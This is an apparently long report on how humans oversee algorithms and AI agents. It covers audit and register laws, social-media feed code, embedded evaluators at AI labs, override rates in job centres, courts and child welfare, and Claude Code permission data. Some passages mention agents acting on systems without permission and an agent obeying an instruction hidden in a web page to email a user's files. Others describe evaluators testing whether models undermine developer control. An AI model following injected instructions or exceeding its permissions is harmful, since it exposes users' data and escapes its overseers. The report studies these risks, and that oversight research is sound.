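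The effect of stakes is harder to predict. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that "these tasks felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more on a serious task. A caseworker whose mistake could leave a family without money might well be more careful. But they might also hesitate to clear a claim because they would have to write a report to the supervisor, which the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did not have to do.

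Most participants also worked alone. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan can normally show it to a colleague, and the graders in the workshops said they wanted to talk to other overseers. Colleagues may catch errors that one person misses, or they may reassure each other that the software is usually right. Researchers cannot tell which happens by studying reviewers who work alone.

Randomised trials in real workplaces avoid many of these problems. *Man and machine* reports that the first such trial of a risk score with judges found no clear effect of giving them the score, and that judges who received it followed its recommendations 70% of the time. The cases, careers and consequences were real, but the researchers could no longer tell whether every decision was right. If a judge detains someone whom the score rated as safe to release, nobody finds out whether that person would have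 come back to court.

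## Transparency and audit rules in practice

The researchers in these experiments knew how many people took part and what each person did. Governments that require organisations to disclose their algorithms or have them audited usually know much less. They can count audits and register entries, but they rarely have a list of all the algorithms that should have been audited or registered.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

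Since 5 July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) reports that the employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

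The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains, the auditor divides the tool's selection rate for one race or gender category by the highest selection rate of any category. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the tool selects 40 of the women and 60 of the men. The rates are 20% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.67.

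New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the impact ratio of their hiring tools but sets no minimum. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, yet under this law an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant might cite the ratio in a lawsuit under another law, which gives employers a reason not to publish it.

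The ratio is easy to misread. If a tool treated men and women alike, a gap this large among 400 applicants would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. If it selected 4 of 20 women and 6 of 20 men, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. If the tool selected 140 of the 200 women and 160 of the 200 men, the gap would still be ten percentage points, but the ratio would rise to 0.875. Nor does a ratio close to 1 show that a tool is useful for hiring, since picking people at random would produce the same result.

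The rules let auditors decide much of how an audit is done. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process. If recruiters interview everyone the tool selected and hire 10 of the women and 12 of the men, an audit of the tool gives a ratio of 0.67, while an audit of the process compares hiring rates of 5% for women and 6% for men and gives 0.83. Both figures are correct, but only the second is above the regulators' usual threshold. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits published under the law and built software to produce such audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, lists the reliability of the data and the choice of demographic groups among the problems that other cities should fix before copying the law.

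### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found 13 of the notices that candidates are supposed to receive and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites another research group's count, which found only 19 audits in the law's first six months.

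The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, for instance if the employer relies on a score alone or gives it more weight than any other factor. An employer whose recruiters also read every CV may conclude that it needs no audit. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, adding a human reviewer can take a system outside the rules, even if the reviewer changes nothing.

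An employer with no published audit may use no hiring software, use software outside the law's definition, or be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They could measure how much employers published, but not what share of covered employers obeyed the law.

The city agency that enforces the law has better powers to investigate, but it did not use them well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the agency had found one possible breach and the Comptroller's staff found 17. Some companies may account for more than one of the 17, so the figures do not mean that half the companies broke the law.

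DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had particular trouble with employers who disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller's office that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The agency did few checks on its own initiative, and applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. Applicants who did know might still have failed to get through, since the city's helpline misdirected about three quarters of the auditors' test calls.

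Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. More inspections would help, but the definition of a covered tool would still let many employers opt out. A simple fix would be to require every large employer to file a statement, even if only to say that it uses no such tool, so that a missing statement would be a breach anyone could see.

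### Counting entries in public registers

Registers are a milder form of openness. A public body describes each algorithm it uses, usually in a few paragraphs, and the government puts the descriptions on one website. The Dutch count in the table comes from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), and the British one from Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, which gathered all the records into one dataset. The Canadian count is from 2024 and comes from Joanna Redden's research group at Western University.

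| Scheme | Who is supposed to publish | Entries | Known omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | National departments, which have promised parliament to do so; municipalities may join | 1,450 on 5 June 2026 | Many municipalities, and part of the tax authority's list |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government, for tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public | 136, from 73 public bodies | Most councils and police forces, which need not take part |
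| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessments | Federal bodies that automate decisions about people, wholly or partly | 18 in 2024 | Tools that staff use for other purposes |

The Dutch algorithm register grew from 109 entries when it opened in December 2022 to 291 by February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes*. The number of entries reflects who reports more than who uses algorithms. Asten, a town of about 17,000 people, has published 13 descriptions, while Breda, with more than ten times as many people, has published two. Maastricht has joined the register but published nothing, and Amstelveen has not joined.

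A few Dutch bodies have also said how many entries are missing, which is more useful than the total. The tax authority identified 84 algorithms with a significant effect on people, according to a paper for parliament on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications site. It had dealt with 39 of them, producing 35 entries because it merged some and left out others. According to the same paper, the benefits agency's entries were scheduled for 2026, later than those of the tax and customs authorities, although benefit decisions are among those that people most need to understand. The Netherlands Court of Audit found a larger gap in 2024, when only 5% of the 433 AI systems it counted in central government were in the register.

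British departments had a firmer duty but were slow to comply. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since the government made registration mandatory. By May 2025 there were 59 records, and Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) notes that 53 of them were less than a year old. Press attention probably helped, though the departments were also working towards a target.

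UK government departments had a target of publishing a record for every relevant tool by the end of 2025. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* confirms that they met it, but the target covered only tools they had identified by March 2025, so a tool that a department had overlooked did not count as missing. The target also excluded the public bodies attached to departments. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lists reasons for which departments can withhold information, including law enforcement, commercial interests and the risk that people will game the tool. These reasons can be good ones, but they are likely to apply most often to tools used in fraud detection and policing.

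Canada requires officials to answer a long questionnaire about a planned system. Their answers set its impact level, from I to IV, which determines the safeguards it needs, such as outside review or a human decision-maker. The government's website listed 18 of these assessments, while Redden's group found 303 automated tools in use or under trial across the federal government, mostly by searching public documents and news reports. Many of the 303 do not make decisions about people and may not have needed an assessment. In November 2025 the government published a separate register of over 400 AI systems, which makes it easier for outsiders to ask which systems should have been assessed.

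New York City also keeps a list of its agencies' algorithms. A 2026 state audit criticised how the city compiles the list. The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). In response, a city spokesperson said the latest annual report had a record number of entries.

So far, outsiders have mostly used these registers to count what is missing from them. This is useful because a journalist who knows that a system exists can request its error rates. But a benefit claimant who looks up the system that flagged them will usually learn its purpose, not whether it flagged them correctly.

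### What X's code showed

Social media companies face different demands because the public already knows that their algorithms exist. In March 2023, Twitter (now X) voluntarily published much of the code that chooses posts for its main feed. The code and its documentation showed that a model predicted how likely each reader was to like, reply to or report a post, among other actions. The program multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369.

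Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking a calm post and a 1% chance of replying to it. Its score is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5, or 0.185. An irritating post with a 4% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.56, about three times as much. If there is also a 0.1% chance that the reader will report the irritating post, its score falls by 0.369, to 0.191, which is still slightly higher than the calm post's.

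X's disclosure showed that a reply counted as much as 27 likes, even if it consisted of insults. But as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), X withheld the trained model that estimated how likely users were to respond to a post, so nobody outside the company could check which posts it favoured. Readers of the published code also found labels marking whether a post's author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. X said it used the labels only for statistics, and quickly removed them. Outsiders could see that the labels were gone, but could not check how X had used them.

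Researchers learned more about the effects of Twitter's algorithm by studying the feed itself. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues recorded what the algorithm showed roughly 800 American users and what they would have seen in a chronological feed. The political posts it chose were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and users did not prefer them to the chronological ones. The study needed data rather than code, and Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data at around the same time. Large-scale access reportedly cost at least $42,000 a month.

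X published the code for a new system in January 2026. A model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's AI company, replaces most of the hand-written rules. The release listed the actions that the model predicts but left out their weights, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation above for the new feed.

### Audits, data and fines under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine companies that don't comply up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

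The Commission decides which services are in this group and publishes the list, so a missing audit report is easier to notice than in New York. It named the first 19 services in April 2023, and their first audits came out in late 2024. Auditors must assess a service against each of its duties, which is a much broader task than calculating an impact ratio. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, which gives an auditor who hopes to be hired again the next year a reason to be lenient.

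The Act also makes platforms send the Commission a short explanation each time they remove or restrict a post, which the Commission publishes in a database. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues analysed all 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Many were inconsistent, and X's had the most problems, so the number of entries alone is not a reliable measure of openness.

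In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. It found that X's paid "verified" badges misled users, that its advertising archive was hard to use, and that it put unnecessary obstacles in the way of researchers who wanted public data. These findings did not cover what the feed recommends, which the Commission was investigating separately. X challenged the fine in court.

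The finding on data may matter most, since researchers have learned more from feeds than from code. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request non-public data to study risks to society. A platform may ask the regulator to amend a request on grounds such as trade secrets, but the platform does not make the final decision.

### How openly companies document their AI agents

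No comparable law specifically requires companies to publish safety tests of AI agents, so researchers have to rely on what developers volunteer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. The agents included chat assistants, browser agents that click through websites for a user, and business tools.

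Browser agents were the most autonomous. The AI Agent Index website places them at levels 4 and 5 on a five-level scale, where the user has little chance to step in during a task. They were also among the worst documented. A press summary, *Study* (2026), states that the researchers found no information on 64% of the safety items they looked for in browser agents. Only 4 of the 30 agents in the index had their own safety documents. Developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents.

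Companies often publish tests of the underlying model rather than the agent built on it, but these tests can miss what happens once the model has tools. For example, a model may refuse to write a threatening letter in a chat, but an agent built on it may follow an instruction hidden in a web page and email someone's files to a stranger.

A company with an empty field in the index may have tested its agent and published nothing, much like the silent employers in New York. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had replied by publication, and developers sent substantive comments on 4 of the 30 agents. Companies have also updated many of these products since, so the index is better evidence of how companies treat disclosure than of what any particular agent does today.

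Developers may also be disclosing less about the underlying models. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates this disclosure, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The index's criteria changed between the two editions, so part of the fall may be due to stricter questions.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

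In late 2026, two leading AI companies began letting outside researchers work on their premises after several incidents in which AI agents had acted on systems without permission. This arrangement resembles the "qualified transparency" that Pasquale proposed for credit scores, in which a trusted group sees what the public cannot. No law required this access, but the companies had promised outside evaluation in an accord with the White House, and their chief executives had gone further in public statements.

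Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team had been working at the company since 12 August and stayed until 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

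In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Readers therefore have the conclusion and a table of the kinds of evidence behind it, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgment.

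There is some reason to trust it. On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published the second finding. METR's findings on the pace of research prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

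OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Transluce will review the company's internal safety tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

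Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms in unusual detail:

| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. Anthropic has no veto | Its view of whether each redaction was justified |
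| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Statements by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | How redactions, or a refusal to confirm a statement, limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected tests | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

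Anthropic's narrow redaction categories improve on the terms of METR's autumn assessment, which let the company redact any non-public information. The assessment began before the October announcement, which may explain the difference. The next report will show how much the new terms change.

The rule on internal models seems to be the most serious restriction at OpenAI. A company often uses a new model for its own research before releasing it, and if Transluce found that such a model deceived its users, the public would not hear about it from Transluce. The full report would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee fits Bovens's idea of a forum better than the public does because it can question managers, but it belongs to the organisation under review.

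OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. This rule could easily deter the employees with the most worrying things to report. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that such arrangements have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen them.

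Funding is a further difficulty. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Auditors under Local Law 144 and the Digital Services Act face the same conflict of interest, but the law requires their clients to hire an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI could end their arrangements whenever an evaluator became inconvenient.

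## How people supervise algorithms at work

Audit reports and public registers describe software but seldom cover what staff do with its output. Some organisations count overrides, which are decisions where a person departed from the system's recommendation. These counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and both defenders and critics of human oversight cite them.

### What an override rate can mean

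For yes-or-no decisions, the override rate depends on the system's error rate (e), the reviewer's hit rate (H) and the reviewer's false-alarm rate (F):

override rate = e × H + (1 − e) × F

Someone who knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. All three reviewers in this table override 4% of decisions:

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Wrong ones reversed | Correct ones reversed | Errors after review |
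|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 300 | 4% | 4% | 316 |
| 10 | 50% | 3.5% | about 40 |

The first reviewer is perfect. The second picks files at random while a bad system does great harm, and the third has some skill but makes a good system worse.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. If clinicians dismiss nine alerts in ten, they may be careless, or the software may raise too many alerts.

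To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out which decisions were right. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) did this for 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation may have thought they were using their experience, but they ended up with worse hires, judged by how long the workers stayed.

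### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 items of information. Most of the money for training and subsidised jobs went to profile II. The program put around 30% of people in profile III, and in practice job centres offered them little. Clerks could change a person's profile, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that early statistics showed them doing so in just under 1% of cases. In later counts, the share was still below 4%.

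In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Clerks had to justify a profile only if they changed it, so accepting the computer's profile was less work. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff also mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

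The override rate also left out some of what the clerks did. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff working around the algorithm without openly correcting it. A clerk who thought someone belonged in profile II could enter slightly different answers to the questionnaire until the program assigned that profile, and the records would then show no override.

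The correct profile for each person was also unclear. By law the profile was meant to match a person's needs, but the ministry tuned the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%, which it expected to affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed. This adjustment probably had more effect than all the corrections clerks made openly.

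*How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the same system, sorts the influences on clerks into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It argues that earlier research paid too much attention to the limits of human thinking. The Polish case supports this, since many clerks seem to have doubted the computer's answer but left it unchanged. The case can't show how many people would have been better off if the clerks had acted on their doubts.

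### American judges

Judges have much more freedom to disagree, and they use it. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

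Alex Albright studied the effect on racial disparities in the same state. According to the summary in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the gap between Black and white defendants grew because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Suppose that 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants have low scores, and that judges override the scores of 30% of the Black defendants and 20% of the white defendants. Then 100 more Black defendants than white defendants have to find bail money, even though both groups had low scores.

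Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac looked at sentencing in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores from an algorithm and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Part of the reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the algorithm rated as high-risk largely because of their age. These overrides were mistakes if the only goal is to prevent crime. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, and a judge who gives one for that reason has not misread the score.

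*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether judges' overrides help. It develops a way to estimate how accurate bail overrides were, even though outcomes are missing for people whom judges detained. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of that 90% did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. An average over all the judges would have hidden this smaller group, whom a court would want to learn from.

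### Facial recognition in London

For a 2019 report, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched officers at six of the London police's trials of live facial recognition. The software compared passing faces with a watchlist and alerted officers to possible matches. Officers assessed 42 alerts, rejecting 16 and accepting 26. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers checked the identity of the other 22 and found that the software had identified eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

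Nobody knows how many of the 16 rejected alerts were correct, because officers didn't stop those people. At best, all 16 were wrong, and the officers caught 16 of 30 wrong matches, or 53%. They would then have raised the share of correct matches from 21% to 36%, though most of the people they stopped were still the wrong ones.

The software has become far more accurate since then. For the year to September 2025, the London force reported ten false alerts out of about 2,000. At that rate, an officer who accepted every alert would be right more than 99% of the time, while rejecting 38% of them, as officers did in the trials, would mean missing hundreds of wanted people.

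### The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a software fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers there have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. The score estimates how likely the children are to be removed from home or referred again. If the estimated risk of removal is in the top three bands, the software labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to drop it.

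For some time the software miscalculated some of its inputs, often by reading entries in a family's records as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch, excluding calls that workers were legally required to investigate.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The workers seem to have chosen well, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the others in that range.

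Workers were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases mistakenly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, so they did better than chance at overriding mistaken labels.

The workers compensated for the fault in individual cases, apparently without discovering it, and may not even have noticed that particular scores were wrong. Someone who hears an alarming call and reads a long family history might decide to investigate and pay little attention to the score. The fault was also easier to work around than most, because the workers had the correct records on their own screens. If a model had learned to overestimate the risk in poor families, the records would not reveal the error in the same way.

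Later studies of child protection are mostly positive too. Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the Allegheny workers' decisions with what the algorithm alone would have done. The workers cut the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated from 20% to 9%. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in which workers made some child protection decisions with a risk tool and others without it. Access to the tool reduced hospital visits for child injuries by roughly 30%, although the workers did not simply follow the scores. The tool may have freed them to focus on other details of the allegation.

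### Why the Allegheny workers did better

De-Arteaga and colleagues think three things helped. The workers had information that did not come from the score, they had time to look at it, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. They were also allowed to disagree. The other cases offer a rough test of this explanation:

| Overseers | Independent information | Authority to disagree | Time | Result |
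|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline workers | The call and the full records | Yes, with approval for the highest risks | Enough to check records | Made up for many scores that were too low |
| Polish clerks | An interview with the person | On paper, but they feared their supervisors | Very little | Almost no open corrections |
| Judges setting bail | The case file and a hearing | Full | Often minutes | Many overrides, most judges no better than chance |
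| London officers | Little beyond the two faces the software had compared | Full | Seconds to minutes | Caught about half of the wrong matches at best |

The Polish clerks had met the person and still changed very little, so information is not enough. Authority is not enough either, since judges have more of it than anyone else in the table. Angelova and colleagues found that the successful judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, which fits the explanation well.

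Formal rules seem to matter less than how managers apply them. An Allegheny worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop a mandatory case, whereas a Polish clerk only had to give a reason. Despite the stricter rule, Allegheny workers overrode a third of the mandatory labels.

However, the four workplaces compared here differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied one factor at a time. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) advise American benefits agencies to give overseers dedicated time, training and support to overturn decisions. But they admit that existing research does not show which method of oversight suits benefits programs.

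The advantage of having learned the job without the tool may not last. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish endoscopists who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so some other change at the clinics may have caused the decline. But Bainbridge predicted this kind of decline, and it appeared within months. Hotline workers hired after 2016 have never done the job without a score, so it would be useful to repeat the Allegheny study with them.

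### How people supervise AI agents

AI agents leave much more detailed records of supervision than courts or job centres do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from late 2025 and early 2026, including those of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. Users could also let it run without asking and interrupt it at any time.

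| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops or the user interrupts it. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in users' strategy, from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in when necessary (being "on the loop").

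That is plausible, but there are other explanations. New users may not have found the setting yet, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The data on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have worked differently from the start.

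Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, and privacy rules kept researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

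People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none. Claude Code partly makes up for the lower supervision by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it is unknown whether it stops at the right moments.

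### What a 97% approval rate hides

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. It is easier to form an opinion about a plan than about a shell command, and users may reject a plan only because they have thought of a better one. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off altogether.

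Because most commands are harmless, even a careful user might approve 97% of them. To find out how careful people were, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

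An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. But the comparison leaves out how many harmless commands each would have blocked, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully.

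Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Some of that increase occurs simply because the software no longer pauses for permission at every step, so it is not evidence that people trust the agent nine times as much or supervise it any worse.

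### The missing comparison group

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so this difference does not show that auto mode prevents harm. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more dangerous work. The safety systems may also have flagged sessions differently in the two groups.

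The Allegheny data are similarly puzzling. Before the tool arrived, workers investigated 58% of the families that a correct calculation would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%, and the rate was about the same even when the fault had given the family a low score. The increase should have been much smaller for those families if the displayed score had caused it. Perhaps the launch made everyone check the records more carefully, or the fault mostly affected families whose calls were alarming anyway. It is hard to tell without a comparison group of workers who never got the tool.

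*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, where researchers also ran a randomised trial. Unlike an override rate, a transcript can show whether anyone mentioned the risk score before the team decided.

### Where the field and the laboratory disagree

In most of the experiments described earlier, the main danger was people following wrong advice. In American courts, judges more often ignored advice that was better than their own judgment. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than a person.

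De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains much of the difference between automation bias and algorithm aversion. Researchers have mostly found automation bias when there is a fact to discover, such as a fault in a cockpit or a disease on a scan, and algorithm aversion when people predict behaviour, which every forecaster sometimes gets wrong. The pattern is only approximate, since the Polish clerks classified people's prospects but hardly ever overrode the program. Their fear of supervisors may have mattered more than the type of task.

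Evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people supervise AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who had used coding agents more were no better at fixing hidden defects, while Anthropic's experienced users interrupted agents almost twice as often as new users did. Both findings can be true if experienced users have learned when to redirect an agent but not how to find defects that the obvious tests miss.

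Organisations could settle some of these questions themselves. An agency could hide the score in a random 5% of cases, let staff decide those cases without it, and compare the results a year later. This would be much easier to justify than showing staff false scores.

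## Surveys and public deliberation on how algorithms should behave

Whether Virginia's judges were wrong to be lenient towards young defendants depends on what sentencing is for. Staff and auditors can check an algorithm against an aim once somebody has chosen one. Rahwan wanted the people affected to choose that aim, and since 2016 researchers, companies and governments have tried several ways of asking them.

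### The Moral Machine

Rahwan's group at MIT opened the Moral Machine website in 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose which of two outcomes they prefer. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) describes a typical session as 13 dilemmas built from 20 characters, who differ in age, gender, fitness, social status and species. Some are passengers, while others are pedestrians crossing on a green or red light.

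The Moral Machine website generates dilemmas at random so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects visitors' choices. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists nine such features and describes the score for each as a difference between two probabilities. If visitors spared young characters 70% of the time and old ones 30%, the score for age would be 0.4.

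Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. *What should AI see?* (2022) reports more than 40 million decisions by over two million people. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied between countries. The table uses figures from *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), on a scale where 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 is the strongest.

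| Preference for sparing | USA | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japan's 0.00 means only that Japanese visitors cared less about the number of deaths than visitors from any other ranked country, not that they were indifferent to it.

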